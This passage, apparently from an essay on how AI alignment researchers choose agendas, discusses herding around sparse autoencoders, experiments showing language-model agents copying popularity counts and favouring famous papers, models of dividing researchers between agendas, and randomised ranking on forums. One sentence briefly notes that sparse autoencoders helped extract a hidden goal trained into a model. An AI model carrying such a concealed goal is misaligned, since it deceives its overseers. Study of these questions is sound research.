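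The history of SAEs partly supports this reply. According to Google DeepMind, SAEs helped researchers discover that models internally distinguish people and things they know facts about from those they don't. SAEs also helped extract a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. But these successes don't show that SAEs were the best use of so much effort, and the theorists' alternative has no comparable test of success.

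Streetlight research also differs from herding. A hundred researchers could each choose SAEs because the experiments were easy to run, without knowing about the others. A measure of usefulness that was harder to game might change their choice.

### When approval stands in for quality

A more worrying explanation is that alignment researchers judge work by the opinions of respected researchers, because nobody can yet observe whether a result will make a future AI system safe. Newcomers gain respect by producing work that those researchers approve of, and eventually become judges themselves. A mistaken idea of good research could last a long time this way, because the people with the authority to correct it would owe their positions to it.

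Critics of SAEs complain that negative results carried little weight until influential insiders repeated them. Such a pattern would suggest deference, but careful readers also have a reason to take insiders' criticism more seriously. Suppose SAEs are equally likely to be useful or not. A sceptical outsider would publish a negative result 40% of the time if they are useful and 80% of the time if they are not. After seeing one, a reader should give the sceptics' view a probability of

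0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

A team that has invested heavily in SAEs would be slower to criticise them, say 5% of the time if they are useful and 40% if they are not. Its negative result should raise the probability to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 89%

Readers who changed their minds only after Google DeepMind's post may therefore have been reasoning well.

The field's leaders also did not protect the agenda, although the argument about entrenched approval might suggest that they would. Nanda co-authored both Gemma Scope and the negative results, and AxBench thanks Nanda for suggestions on choosing SAE directions. Status may explain why others followed the leaders, but not why the leaders changed course. The same leaders now urge researchers to join the turn to pragmatic interpretability, and anyone who does so only on their authority is herding again. But they also advise testing methods on concrete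 tasks, so followers at least have a way to check their advice.

Deference should be more common when readers can't rely on independent checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten alignment papers, of which two were on mechanistic interpretability. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With no cases among n papers, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Navaie used is

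3.84 / (n + 3.84)

or 27.8% for ten papers. If they are representative, the practice is uncommon. For the two interpretability papers alone, the same formula gives 66%, so they tell us almost nothing about that field. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone, and describes them as a pilot for a larger study.

The measure also misses most replications, because a paper can cite only checks done before it appeared. AxBench and the work on partly random SAEs independently tested earlier claims about SAEs, and other groups reproduced emergent misalignment within months, but the original papers could not have cited these later checks. The audit is therefore better evidence that authors seldom arrange outside checks before publication than that nobody checks their claims.

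In a second exercise in the same paper, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on reproducibility and adversarial verification. The published averages are 0.75 for four papers on learning from human preferences, 0 for two on red-teaming, and 1 for each of the other two, one of which was on mechanistic interpretability. These averages contradict Navaie's statement that scores were near zero in every group. The average across all eight papers is 0.63, between "absent" and "partial". Neither exercise scored ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, so they can't show that alignment research is unusually lax.

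When research gets little checking before publication, deferring to others is more tempting, especially for newcomers who must choose a topic within weeks. But this doesn't show that they chose SAEs out of deference. Navaie also cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. That is more direct evidence of a habit of deference, though it isn't specifically about SAEs.

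### What would settle the case

The most useful missing record is a monthly count of the SAE projects that researchers started, separating newcomers from people already working on SAEs. Start dates matter because a paper published in mid-2025 may reflect a choice made in 2024. Comparing the count with the dates of the main results would show whether interest followed new evidence or kept growing without it. The dates of grants and job advertisements would show whether money arrived before or after the researchers.

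Researchers' private forecasts from that time would help to separate copying from ambition. Suppose someone had asked them confidentially in mid-2024 how likely an SAE probe was to beat an ordinary one. Low forecasts from people working on SAEs would suggest that they chose the topic because of their careers, their mentors or the ease of the experiments. Forecasts that rose with the popularity of SAEs, without new results, would suggest copying. Asking now would be much less informative, because people who know the outcome tend to remember having had doubts.

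Groups could also disclose unpublished comparisons of SAEs with simple methods. Published negative results were rare before 2025, either because few people had made such comparisons or because people who made them kept disappointing results to themselves. In the first case, the field failed to run tests that required little effort. In the second, researchers lacked evidence that their colleagues already had, and many may have joined an agenda whose problems were known in several laboratories.

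An experiment could still measure deference directly. Researchers would read an unfamiliar interpretability result attributed to a famous laboratory, an unknown university or no one, then say how much time they would spend following it up. If the famous name raised that figure even among specialists who had read the methods and data, reputation would be influencing them beyond the evidence itself. Repeating the experiment with a paper that reports a negative result would show whether the famous name also speeds up a research agenda's decline.

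## What changes when AI systems choose what to read?

AI systems now search the literature and help write papers, so they, like human readers, see how popular a paper is. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) adapts the Music Lab experiment from songs to research papers to test how AI agents respond to popularity.

### Music Lab with AI agents

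Chupilkin ran 1,000 agents in ten separate communities of 100. Each agent was a fresh run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no memory of other runs. It received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, in random order and without the authors' names, and could choose any number to read in full. In five of the communities, each agent also saw how many earlier agents in its community had chosen each paper.

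| | No counts | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers chosen at least once in a typical community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers chosen at least once in all five communities together | 90 | 73 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Difference between communities (0 = same shares, 1 = no overlap) | 0.073 | 0.106 |

Every community that saw counts had shorter lists and a higher Gini coefficient than every community that didn't.

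These coefficients are far above Music Lab's, partly because copies of one model agree about most papers before they see any counts. If 100 agents all chose the same k papers and no others, the coefficient would be

1 − k/114

which is 0.85 for 17.29 papers and 0.87 for 14.32. The communities that saw counts, at 0.844, were therefore close to complete agreement.

The counts hardly changed which papers led. The two conditions ranked the papers almost identically (rank correlation 0.953), and all 1,000 agents chose one particular paper. The papers that lost choices were mostly ones that few agents chose anyway. This could happen without copying if the counts made agents choosier, since an agent that drops its three weakest choices also narrows the community's coverage. Chupilkin randomly deleted choices until every community had the same number, and the gap between the Gini coefficients remained.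 But a choosier agent would drop its weakest choices, not random ones, so this check doesn't rule out choosiness as the explanation.

The differences between communities are better evidence of copying. In communities where agents saw counts, a paper with an unexpected lead of 10 percentage points among the first ten agents kept about 3.1 points of that lead among the other 90, compared with 0.2 points where agents saw no counts.

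### A random head start

In a further experiment, Chupilkin gave some papers false counts. The experiment used 20 papers of middling appeal, each chosen by between 10% and 70% of the agents who saw no counts, and ten pairs of new communities with ten agents in each community. For each pair, Chupilkin randomly split the 20 papers into two sets of ten, A and B. In one community, the papers in set A started with five choices each and those in set B with none. In the other, the starting counts were reversed. Agents in both communities could still choose from all 114 papers.

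The pairing let Chupilkin compare each paper with itself. A paper with an attractive abstract is equally attractive in both communities, so its appeal can't explain why agents choose it more often in one of them. Not counting the false choices, agents chose papers with a head start 60% of the time and the same papers without one 14.45% of the time. The difference went the same way in all ten pairs. It was 43 percentage points among the first five agents and 48 among the last five, so it showed no sign of fading.

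The false counts were an unusually strong signal. The first agent in each community saw ten papers with five choices each and 104 with none, as if five predecessors had all chosen the same ten papers and none of the usual favourites. Chance early choices would seldom produce counts like these. The gap also includes any choices that papers without a head start lost to those with one. Ten agents are also too few to show whether the error would eventually correct itself, as it did in van de Rijt's experiment after hundreds of people had chosen.

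Unlike the first choices in a cascade, earlier choices here contained almost no new evidence, because every agent was the same model reading the same abstracts. The agents' instructions didn't include this information. A researcher could make the same mistake by treating three colleagues' recommendations of a paper as independent when all three heard about it from the same chatbot.

The experiment used one model and one economics journal, and choosing a paper took no effort because the agents didn't have to read it afterwards. It also can't show whether the neglected papers deserved more attention. The agents' choices correlated only weakly with real citations (0.29 without counts and 0.24 with them) and hardly at all with downloads, and neither citations nor downloads measure quality.

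### Agreement without any signal

Models can also converge on the same papers without seeing anyone else's choices. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They hid the citation counts, invented authors' names and shuffled the years. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw a random 30 of the papers and could cite at most ten.

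The twelve most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choices. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper had appeared about 30 times. The models mostly favoured the same papers, typically ones about core methods, and models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when it repeated the task with paraphrased abstracts, so it wasn't relying on familiar wording, though it may still have recognised the papers from their content.

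Mixing models only partly reduces excess concentration. The best mixture Alemohammad and colleagues found still had about 55% of the average model's excess concentration, compared with 60% for the least concentrated single model.

Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks, and their combined choices were no more concentrated than chance. Experts might have more varied interests than models do, but one expert did a large share of the tasks, and people who picked quickly could also make choices that look random. If some of the papers were better to cite than others, spreading citations evenly would not be desirable.

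### Famous papers first

When models suggest references from memory, they favour work that is already highly cited. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, about 90% were in the most cited 10% of their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' actual references. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, found a similar preference with papers from four AI conferences, the setting closest to alignment research.

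*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, whereas the typical paper in the same fields had 50 to 100. Limited memory could explain this gap, since models are more likely to get obscure papers wrong and the comparison leaves out wrong references. But the two models that invented the most references had the weakest preference for famous work, the opposite of what poor memory alone would produce.

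In *Citing Less Critically* (September 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues removed about 64,000 sentences with citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements. The papers were newer than the models' training data. The works the models cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works cited in the original sentences. The difference was much smaller when the model's sentence criticised the cited work, and in such sentences two models cited papers with fewer citations than people did.

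Giving a model search results doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the results often show where a paper was published and how often it has been cited. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by asking them to choose the best of ten papers for each query. When prominent and obscure papers swapped authors, venues and citation counts but kept their titles and abstracts, the recommendation changed 39% of the time. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but they tended to favour papers with more prestigious details. In a pilot with three small models, the venue's prestige mattered more than the citation count.

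### Do AI tools narrow research itself?

The papers a model reads could also limit the ideas it proposes. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI systems sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 research ideas in 12 scientific fields. They mapped these ideas and human papers to points, with similar texts closer together. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for two human papers. AI ideas were more concentrated than human papers in every field except mathematics.

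The ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human research did (0.322 compared with 0.410). About 90% introduced a method absent from those papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question. Systems with a search tool moved further from the starting papers than a model without one, but not as far as people did.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. The AI systems had to work from all five papers, while a human paper counted as later research if it cited just one, so it could more easily be about something else. All the AI ideas also came from just a few models, and a shared writing style can make texts look more similar than their content is. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including the one Chupilkin used, but better models may not produce a wider range of ideas. The narrowest ideas in the study came from GPT-5.4, a leading commercial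 model, not from the four smaller open ones.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers built on the same result without engaging with each other's work. The narrowing seems to occur mainly because AI is useful where data are plentiful, which resembles the "streetlight" complaint about alignment research.

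AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the total and appeared alongside the rest, so the 4.63% figure doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, studied mostly older machine learning methods, and could not establish that AI caused the differences. Their study is about scientists using AI as a research tool, so it provides little evidence about what happens when AI chooses what to read.

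### What could this mean for alignment research?

None of these experiments used a collection of alignment papers, but alignment researchers use the same models. If models write more of the reference lists, existing gaps in attention could grow faster. Suppose that two equally good papers have 80 and 20 citations. If researchers cite them in proportion to those counts, the leader can expect 80 of the next hundred citations, and its share stays at 80%. Now suppose that models write half of the references and respond more strongly, in proportion to the square of the counts. The leader then gets

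0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 94 = 87

of the next hundred. Its share of all citations rises to about 84%, and the rise continues as the gap widens.

Relying on the same model would also remove much of the benefit of having many readers. In the earlier example, the majority of eleven independent readers was right 92% of the time. If all eleven had got their impression from one model that was right 70% of the time, the majority would be right only 70% of the time. Someone who saw eleven people join an agenda might not know they had all consulted the same model.

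Criticism could become rarer too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 19% of people's citations criticised or contrasted with the cited work, compared with 11% to 17% of the models'. When a model replaced a critical sentence written by a person, its version endorsed the work it cited 12.5% to 31% of the time. The models couldn't see the original sentences, so they weren't deliberately softening them. But public criticism is what breaks a cascade, and a newcomer who read only model-written summaries of sparse autoencoders might take longer to learn about the negative results.

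*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) describes how Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, searches an index of academic papers. That index would presumably not include work that exists only on the Alignment Forum. Theorists publish there more often than experimenters do, so relying on such tools could make research agendas look even more unequal in size than they are.

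AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work with people in their own group, so models could show them relevant papers that nobody in their circle had mentioned. In the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace, people cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while models did so at most 1.6% of the time.

### Could models find neglected work?

An AI agent could read all 1,282 AI safety papers from the 2025 conferences instead of guessing from vote counts which ones to open. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that reading the whole query paper and following chains of references finds about ten times as much of the relevant literature as an ordinary keyword search. Asta has also spread its citations widely, citing about 2 million publications roughly 4 million times across 113,000 queries.

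Other tests are less encouraging. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best research agent found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired later research, and about half of those papers never appeared in any search an agent made. In *SciNet* (2026), the best results included only 1.5% of the most novel papers and 4.7% of the most disruptive ones. People also cite papers for social reasons, so missing a paper that experts cited isn't always a mistake. But that doesn't easily explain the failure to find novel work.

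Reading everything would not stop AI systems from favouring some papers. All of Chupilkin's agents saw every abstract and still left out many papers. When Alemohammad and colleagues set no limit on citations in a pilot, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favourites. Favourites appeared when the list had to be short, which is what most people want when they ask for reading suggestions.

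Telling a model to ignore prestige has mixed results. Jinadu and colleagues found that such instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more than they reduced its effect on recommendations. A mild version made three leading commercial models more sensitive to prestige. Tang and Yang's systems had instructions to be original, in one case to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", but their ideas still stayed close to the starting papers. Neither experiment asked models to look for neglected papers, which might work better.

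Changing what the agents see may be more reliable than telling them to ignore it. In Chupilkin's experiment, hiding the counts raised collective coverage from 73 papers to 90. A research group could also divide the work by giving each of 20 agents about 64 of the 1,282 safety papers and asking for its best three, so that the agents couldn't all choose the same favourites. Chupilkin suggests testing such complementary tasks, as well as recommendations that highlight little-explored papers. The group would still need to check the results, because readers sometimes neglect a paper for good reason.

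## When does concentrating on a few agendas harm a field?

A field can do badly even when all its researchers correctly judge which approach is most promising. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by building models by guesswork. They agree that X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays, and they never find the structure because only model-building would have worked. The group should have put a few people on the less promising method. Philosophers call this problem the division of cognitive labour.

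### Ten researchers and two agendas

Suppose that agenda A has a 60% chance of being workable and agenda B a 40% chance, independently of each other, and that the field needs only one of them to succeed. If an agenda is workable, n researchers make it succeed with probability 1 − 0.8^n. With all ten researchers on A, the field's chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 0.54

With seven on A and three on B, A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.8^7) = 0.474 and B with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.8^3) = 0.195. The chance that at least one succeeds is

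1 − (1 − 0.474) × (1 − 0.195) = 0.58

Splitting researchers between A and B helps because each extra person on A adds less than the one before. When nine people already work on A, a tenth raises the field's chance of success by 1.6 percentage points by joining them, or by 3.8 points by starting on B. The field can benefit without finding the best split, since even a five-five split succeeds 56% of the time.

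The answer changes if A is much more likely to work or if an agenda needs a large team.

| Change to the example | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% | 7 and 3 |
| A is 90% likely to be workable, B 10% | 80% | 73% | 10 and 0 |
| No agenda can succeed with fewer than five people | 54% | 47% | 5 and 5 (56%) |
| No agenda can succeed with fewer than six people | 54% | 47% | 10 and 0 |

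If A is 90% likely to be workable, it is worth putting even one person on B only if B's chance is above about 55%, because A will probably succeed anyway. A minimum team size matters less in a bigger field. With twenty researchers and a minimum team size of six, putting everyone on A succeeds 59% of the time, while putting twelve on A and eight on B succeeds 71%.

It also matters whether the agendas would fail for the same reasons. If B can work only when A can, perhaps because both rely on the same assumption about neural networks, the seven-three split succeeds 52% of the time and is worse than concentrating on A. If exactly one of them can work, the split succeeds 67% of the time. Kitcher assumes that two methods can't both succeed, and derives the best number of people to put on the better one:

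n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

Here N is the size of the field, p₁ and p₂ are the agendas' chances of being workable, and k measures how quickly extra people improve the odds (0.22 in the example). The second term doesn't depend on N. When the chances are 60% and 40%, that term is 0.9, so the better agenda should get about six researchers in a field of ten, but only 51 in a field of a hundred. The larger the field, the harder it is to justify a big majority for an agenda that is only somewhat more promising.

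Copying can therefore hurt a field even when it improves each researcher's choice. Suppose that each researcher's own judgment favours the better agenda, A, 70% of the time. If all ten follow their own judgment, seven choose A on average, and the field succeeds about 57% of the time. In an information cascade, nearly all of them would end up on the same agenda, and it would be A about 75% of the time. Each researcher would choose the better agenda more often, but the field would succeed only about 49% of the time.

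### Do rewards spread researchers out?

Kitcher argues that ambition can spread researchers across agendas when pure love of truth does not. Suppose that each agenda that succeeds brings a prize, and that everyone working on it is equally likely to win. If all ten researchers work on A, each has a 5.4% chance of winning, while the first to move to B would have an 8% chance. Researchers keep moving until seven are on A, with a 6.8% chance each, and three are on B, with a 6.5% chance each. Nobody can then gain by switching, and this happens to be the best division for the field.

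Prize-seekers can get stuck on a crowded agenda if the alternative needs a critical mass of researchers, because anyone who switches alone has almost no chance of success. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. Mentors used similar influence to bring more people into sparse autoencoder research, and they could also use it to start a neglected agenda.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses similar reasoning to explain why science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that this rule allocates researchers especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Someone who joins a crowded agenda is unlikely to be first, so the rule gives them a reason to work on something else.

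Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines how the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, might fail to direct people away from fashionable ideas that already have too many followers. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, finds that scientific communities can herd when their members are reluctant to take research risks, and that rewarding risk has a small but significant effect in his models. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule also discourages replication, because whoever confirms a finding gets little credit.

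Credit in alignment depends more on colleagues' approval than it does in Kitcher's model, which assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when someone finds it. If most colleagues work on A, they may give less credit for a result on B, and ambitious researchers would then tend to choose A.

### Can researchers share too much?

A crowded field could still do well by moving on when its favourite agenda fails. Suppose the ten researchers in the first example had twice as much time. If they all worked on A for the first half and switched to B if A hadn't succeeded, they would succeed 70% of the time, which is as good as having seven on A and three on B throughout. The greater danger is that a field drops a good agenda early and never returns to it.

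*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how careful researchers can abandon the better option. In its example, four medical researchers know how well a standard treatment works and wonder whether a new one is better. They put the chance at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the two optimists test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, each with a result that has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Once all four have heard both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tests the treatment again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

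Two such unlucky results occur together 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other test, their estimate would have stayed at 56% and testing would have continued.

In computer simulations, Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where people saw only their own results and those of two neighbours. The rings took much longer but settled on the better option more often, because a run of bad luck discouraged only a few people at a time. In a 2010 version of the model, strong initial opinions protected good options in the same way. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly informed could disagree indefinitely, so the aim is to keep options open temporarily.

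The advantage of sharing less, often called the Zollman effect, depends heavily on the simulation's parameters. In the original simulations, the familiar option succeeded 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested many other values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

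Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting what they shared. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, groups that shared everything found the better option 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for rings. But they took an average of 20 rounds, while the rings took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, there are few researchers and each round produces little data. Even then, they prefer remedies that keep options open without hiding evidence from anyone, such as having some people continue to explore the less promising option, or requiring more data before anyone drops it.

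The best-known historical example of harm from wide sharing has also become doubtful. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Philosophers often blame this study for ending research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers until the 1980s, when two scientists showed that a bacterium was the main cause. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed medical texts from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. Medicine still neglected a correct theory for decades, but apparently not because Palmer's misleading result was widely shared. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other examples will be hard to find.

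In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) now accepts that variety helps with difficult problems but matters little for easy ones. He cites several experiments in which limiting what people knew about one another's attempts sometimes helped the group find better solutions. He also warns that methods that preserve variety slow agreement, and that some can polarise a community.

Alignment resembles the difficult cases in some ways, since many agendas have few researchers and experiments on current models provide little evidence about which approach will work on later ones. But the researchers in these simulations share test results, whereas a karma score or citation count mostly shows what other people chose. A forum could hide its scores without withholding any test results, so the case for hiding popularity doesn't depend on the Zollman effect.

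### What a crowd can do better

The two-agenda example gives the first few researchers on an agenda the largest effect. Kitcher also considers the opposite case, in which little happens until a critical mass of people has gathered. If x is the fraction of a full team working on an agenda, its chance of success is

p(3x² − 2x³)

where p is the chance with a full team. The first tenth of the team provides less than 3% of the agenda's potential, while a tenth added in the middle provides 15%. If the field has enough people for two full teams, it should staff both agendas. If one full team would take everybody, they should all join the better agenda. For sizes in between, the best choice can be to leave both teams slightly short.

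An alignment agenda might need a critical mass of researchers to justify building shared tools and to train newcomers. Google DeepMind used a great deal of computation to make its free collection of sparse autoencoders, which would have been hard to justify for only a few users. Newcomers need supervisors who understand their topic and can tell them which ideas have already failed. A field split into many small agendas might have to build tools and find supervisors separately for each one.

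Several teams working on the same agenda can also replicate each other's results, which would not happen in a field with one team per agenda. Suppose a team gets an encouraging first result 80% of the time on a workable agenda and 20% of the time on a hopeless one. If an agenda starts with a 50% chance of being workable, one encouraging result raises that chance to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%.

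But an agenda can attract more researchers without its results being checked more. Sparse autoencoders attracted many researchers well before rigorous comparisons with simpler methods became common. A replication also adds much less if it uses the same data, tools and measure of success as the original study, so a rival agenda is most useful as a check when it uses different ones.

Keeping a neglected agenda alive often lowers a field's chance of success only slightly, if at all. Moving one of the ten researchers from A to B raises that chance by about two points in the original example, and lowers it by about two points when A is 90% likely to be workable. These figures may understate the harm of letting an agenda die, since the people who knew its methods and past failures will have moved on by the time anyone wants to revive it. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s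 and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was better than everyone giving up, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence at the time.

### Which facts matter for alignment?

Silva and Oduro found that most safety papers at major conferences concern just three topics. This concentration could be sensible or harmful, depending partly on how likely these approaches are to be enough. If that chance were 90%, there would be little reason to move people to other topics. The disappointment with sparse autoencoders suggests that researchers should seldom be so confident. Confidential forecasts from specialists in several agendas would be better evidence of each agenda's chances than the number of people working on it.

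Concentration can also harm a field that needs more than one agenda to succeed. A safe system might need both a way to detect deception and a way to limit the damage if detection fails. If the field in the example needs both A and B, putting everyone on A can never succeed, while an even split succeeds 11% of the time. The field would then have reason to cover several agendas even if everyone agreed on which was the most promising.

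The field's size is another reason to spread researchers across more topics. Those who produced 1,282 conference papers in 2025 can probably staff more than three, though papers are a poor measure of how many researchers are available. Topics probably also need teams of different sizes. A few theorists may be able to make progress in agent foundations, whereas experiments on the largest models need engineers, computing power and a developer's permission.

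Time could reverse the answer. If the ten researchers have half as long, all on A and the seven-three split both succeed about 40% of the time, so the benefit of splitting disappears. With twice as long, the figures are 59% and 70%. Kitcher reaches a similar conclusion about two rival theories, one of which is true. Dividing the field is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the theories' chances of being true, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its problems if enough people work on it. u₁ is the value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start, and also the loss if everyone works on the false one. u₂ is the value of dividing the field and settling later which theory is true. If q₁ is 60%, q₂ is 40% and p is 50%, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than 40% of u₁. A deadline lowers u₂, since an answer that arrives after developers have deployed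 a dangerous system is worth much less.

Someone who expects such systems within three years therefore has more reason to concentrate on a few agendas than someone who expects them in twenty. But a short deadline doesn't count equally against every neglected agenda. A small project that could produce a usable safeguard within a year may still deserve researchers, while a mathematical theory that would take two decades to develop may not, even if it would eventually be the better solution.

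## Would showing readers work at random help?

A forum that wants small research agendas to get attention could shuffle its lists, reserve places for posts that few people have seen, or hide scores until readers have had time to form a view.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) already randomises the order in which readers see new work. Every Monday it emails its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The order used to depend on chance but was the same for everyone. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015) found in *It's Good to be First* that people were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the top paper over the next two years. In September 2015 the NBER announced that each subscriber would get the papers in a different random order, according to Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*. Many subscribers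 may still open only the top paper, but which paper that is now varies between subscribers.

Shuffling does little harm to the NBER's readers because the list covers one week and comes from economists the organisation has already chosen. Posts on an open forum vary much more in quality. A more cautious rule is to shuffle only posts with equal scores, as the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began doing with answers in August 2009. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. New forum posts often have similar low scores, so shuffling ties would reduce the role of luck somewhat, with almost no harm to readers.

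### What exploring costs

Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, studied how search engines that rank by popularity hide good new pages. In their model, visits fall with the 1.5th power of a page's rank, so the 21st-ranked page gets about 1% as many visits as the top page.

One proposal is to fill some places in a popularity ranking at random. Each place has, say, a 10% chance of going to a random page from a pool of unexplored ones, and otherwise goes to the next most popular page. In a simulated community with 10,000 pages and 1,000 visits a day, drawing only on pages that no tracked user had visited worked better than drawing on pages of all kinds, and 10% randomness brought most of the benefit. Randomness was unnecessary where pages already had very heavy traffic.

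Pandey and colleagues also ran a live test with 962 volunteers on a site with several thousand jokes and quotations. One group saw a list ranked strictly by popularity, while the other saw new items inserted just below 20th place. After 45 days, the share of votes that rated an item funny was about 60% higher in the group that saw new items. This supports giving new work a place on the list, but it doesn't test randomness, because the new items always went in at the same position. Jokes also take only seconds to judge, much less time than a research paper.

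The cost of exploring is that readers see worse work in the meantime. Suppose a slot gets 1,000 views a week, and an established post is worth 5 units to each viewer. A random new post is worth only 2 on average, but one in ten is worth 10. Showing a new post for a week therefore costs 3,000 units. If the site can recognise an excellent post after that week, it gains 5 units per view by continuing to show it. The expected gain over the next n weeks is

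0.1 × 5 × 1,000 × n = 500n

Showing posts at random is worthwhile only if an excellent post stays useful for more than six weeks. In the simulations, randomness also helped more when pages lasted longer. A forum whose front page drops everything within days would gain little unless it had another place to keep showing the good posts it found.

### Forty views per post

The example assumes that a week of exposure reveals a post's quality, which depends on how many posts share the views. Suppose a forum reserves two slots with 1,000 views each per week and spreads them over 50 little-seen posts. Each post gets

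2 × 1,000 / 50 = 40 views

If 5% of viewers vote, each post gets two votes on average. Suppose one of the 50 posts is excellent and attracts votes from 10% of viewers, or four votes on average. By luck, about seven of the 49 ordinary posts will get at least four votes, and 42% of the time the excellent one will get fewer than four.

Even a 5% voting rate may be optimistic. Glenski and colleagues estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, nine posts in ten would get no vote from their 40 views. The slots' position on the page matters too. In *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth.

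Showing fewer posts makes the votes much more informative. With five posts a week, each gets 400 views, and an ordinary post averages 20 votes while an excellent one averages 40. A threshold of 30 votes would catch about 96% of excellent posts and let through about 2% of ordinary ones. But the forum would need ten weeks to show the original 50 posts, and more would arrive in that time.

Another option is to use expert readers. Suppose three specialists read each of the 50 posts without seeing one another's verdicts, and each can tell an excellent post from an ordinary one 80% of the time. A majority would recognise the excellent post 90% of the time and wrongly pass about five ordinary ones, leaving a shortlist of around six. This takes 150 readings instead of 2,000 views, but at half an hour per reading, it requires 75 hours of specialists' time every week.

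### Comparing ranking rules

Sites that can't afford specialists have to rely on ordinary votes, but they can choose how to use them. In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) asked people on Mechanical Turk to recommend science stories from a list of 100. They analysed the votes of 1,518 participants, who recommended about nine stories each. Nobody saw vote counts, so earlier votes could affect later ones only through the order of the list.

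One group saw the stories in a random order that changed for each person, and its votes were used to measure each story's appeal. A second group saw the most recommended stories first. A third saw the story with the latest vote first, much as older forums move a thread to the top when somebody replies.

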